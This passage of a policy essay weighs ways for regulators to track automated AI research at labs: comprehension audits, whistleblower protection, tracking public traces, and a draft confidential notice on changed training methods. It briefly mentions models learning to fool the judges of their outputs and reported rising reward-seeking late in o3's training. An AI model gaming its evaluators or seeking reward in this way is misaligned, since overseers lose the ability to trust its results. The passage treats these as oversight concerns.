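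Even with full access, auditors have to choose what to examine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors pick individual contributions, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible. Staff would have to explain the work without help from AI, in a meeting that might last 90 minutes. If nobody understood an important part, the lab would pause any release that depended on it.

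If a share p of contributions would fail an audit, the number of random audits needed for a probability d of finding at least one failure is

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p)

With p at 25% and d at 99%, n rounds up to 17, so 17 audits a quarter could reveal that a lab was losing its understanding of its own research. But if the lab made 2,000 contributions that quarter, 17 random audits would have less than a 1% chance of including a particular new training method. Bodkin and colleagues also let auditors select work for its importance or novelty, but the auditors would first have to notice it.

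A team that understood its method well would pass an audit. The auditors would then know about the method, but their report would be as confidential as the work itself, and the public might see only a redacted version. These audits would also be expensive, because auditors need expert skills and months of access to code and documents.

### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can tell regulators what a lab has left out of its reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025, would protect employees who report security vulnerabilities, legal violations or dangers to the public. Under ARI's blueprint, a whistleblower's report could prompt a government examination.

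Better whistleblower protection alone would rarely expose an absorbed method, because adopting one usually breaks no law. If the law required labs to report when they adopt such methods, failing to do so would be a specific violation that an engineer could disclose.

A lab could have an excellent whistleblowing policy and still tell only a few people how a method works. Automation may further reduce the number of potential witnesses, because nobody can report a change that only AI agents have noticed. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Whistleblowers may also lose their colleagues' trust even if they keep their jobs, and a mistaken report could expose trade secrets needlessly.

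### Inference from public traces

Outsiders can look for absorbed methods without a lab's cooperation by following papers, job moves and the behaviour of released models. Chan and colleagues suggest using sources such as LinkedIn to estimate research headcounts, and company spending to estimate compute use. These estimates could show a lab moving resources into a research area, but they are too coarse to identify a method.

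A tracker that tried to identify absorbed methods would raise many false alarms. Suppose it follows 500 papers, and labs have absorbed the methods from 25 of them. It flags a paper when an author joins a lab whose next model seems to use the paper's method. If the tracker catches 60% of the absorbed methods and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it produces 15 correct flags and about 48 false ones, so about three out of four flags are wrong. The flags could still help an auditor decide what to ask, but publishing them as findings would be irresponsible.

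With five authors per paper, the tracker would also have to follow up to 2,500 people to find those 15 methods. A file that combines their employers, dates of leave and collaborators is much more intrusive than any one profile, even if their job titles are public. An incorrect flag could also suggest that a named researcher had given a university's work to a company or broken a confidentiality agreement.

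Counting researchers by team would avoid most of this, though it would reveal less about particular methods. Whoever runs a tracker could also ask authors for comment before naming them, and look first for distinctive technical details, such as Muon's coefficients, instead of job moves. Labs could still defeat the tracker by telling staff to keep their profiles vague, which would deny those researchers public credit for their work.

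### A model notice

A short confidential notice could tell regulators and auditors where to look. It would work best if each lab first described its current training methods, so that officials could compare later changes with that baseline. The rule could read:

> A developer must file this notice within 14 days of first using a changed method to train a model that staff or customers will use, if (a) the model's outputs now supply data, rewards or settings for training in a way that the baseline does not describe; (b) AI systems now make a training decision that people used to make, such as which data to keep or when to start a run; or (c) the change may make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The notice must state (1) what the model produces and how training uses it; (2) what judges those outputs and how the model might fool it; (3) which decisions people make and what share of the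 outputs they review before use; (4) which models the method has trained and who can use them; (5) which earlier safety results might no longer hold; and (6) which published method is closest, whether or not the idea came from it. The developer may leave out code, prompts and exact settings.

The 14-day limit matches the one Maheshwari and colleagues suggest for updating a safety case. The sixth question avoids the dispute over independent invention, since a lab can say its method resembles SEAL without admitting that it came from SEAL.

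A lab doesn't have to file a notice for routine tuning, such as when engineers raise the number of attempts per mathematics problem from 8 to 16 and lower the learning rate, because the problems, the verifier and the people in charge stay the same. If an agent chose the settings for the first time, the lab would have to file under (b), but it wouldn't have to file again each time the agent adjusted them.

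Now suppose the lab starts a loop in which the model writes study notes and trains on the best ones. Condition (a) applies even though engineers start every run. The lab could answer the six questions in a few lines:

1. The model writes notes on documents, and we fine-tune it on those that work best in short trial runs.
2. We score each trial on questions about the document. The model could learn to write notes that suit our questions and little else.
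3. Engineers choose the settings and start the runs. They read one note in a thousand.
4. We have trained one internal model this way, and all research staff can use it.
5. Our refusal tests may be out of date, because repeated updates can make a model forget earlier training.
6. SEAL.

An official who had never heard of SEAL could read the notice and look up the method's weaknesses the same day. A competitor who stole the notice would learn that the lab uses SEAL, which is valuable information, but would still have to work out the settings.

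The draft misses an important kind of tuning, because a lab could run the same reinforcement learning for ten times as long without meeting any of the three conditions. Yet Højmark and colleagues found much stronger reward-seeking late in o3's training than earlier in the same run. A fourth condition could require a notice when a lab trains a model with more than three times the reinforcement learning compute of any model it has already assessed. If that compute grew 4.1-fold a year, like the training budgets of notable models, the condition would apply about once every nine months.

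Labs could also answer vaguely, for example by saying "the model produces text that we use in fine-tuning," which is true of SEAL, STaR and many other methods. Regulators could reject any answer that wouldn't let a specialist identify the closest published method, and ask an embedded auditor to check the answers they accept. A lab might also divide a large change into ten small ones, but a comparison with the baseline would still reveal the total change.

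Ten labs might make 10,400 training changes in a year. If one in 200 met the conditions, officials would receive only 52 notices.

### Public or confidential disclosure

IFP generally prefers public disclosure, because outside experts could then study trends and improve policy. It thinks the leading US and Chinese labs already understand most industry-wide technical metrics, so publishing them would do little to change who is ahead. It makes an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

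ARI would keep the filings confidential. The public would get only summaries of the safety, evaluation and oversight material and combined figures for the whole industry. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a high-level account and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. They worry that if one lab reveals a large shift of compute towards internal research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. Public reporting could also discourage labs from looking closely for problems they would then have to disclose.

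When disclosures are confidential, the public can't judge whether officials use them well. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a federal process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, although many of its details remain secret. If the office that receives the disclosures is weak or under political pressure, it could ignore a serious warning without anyone outside finding out.

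IFP wants labs to publish technical metrics but opposes laws that would force them to. It would rely instead on pressure from employees and on industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. It reserves legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

IFP doesn't argue this point at length, but its general policy criteria suggest some reasons. It wants measures that cost little if automated research turns out to be safe, don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and don't create a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse. A law requiring detailed technical metrics could fail all three criteria. US labs would have to pay for the reporting and reveal their progress while Chinese labs did not, and officials would gain power over how companies measure their research.

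A voluntary approach would let labs withhold the most useful figures, which they have the most reason to keep private. Competitors could learn where to look from a sudden jump in the contribution of post-training, so a lab might stop publishing its breakdown in the quarter when outsiders most needed it. The model notice also doesn't fit neatly into IFP's distinction between technical metrics and risk management, since it describes a technical change in order to assess a risk.

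Delaying publication could address some concerns on both sides. Officials would receive the full notice within 14 days. A year later, the lab would publish its answers to the third and sixth questions, which would tell the public how closely people had supervised the method and which published work it most resembled. By then, competitors might have learned much of the rest by hiring the lab's staff. After several years of notices, researchers could count how often labs use methods like those in the open literature instead of guessing from authors' careers.
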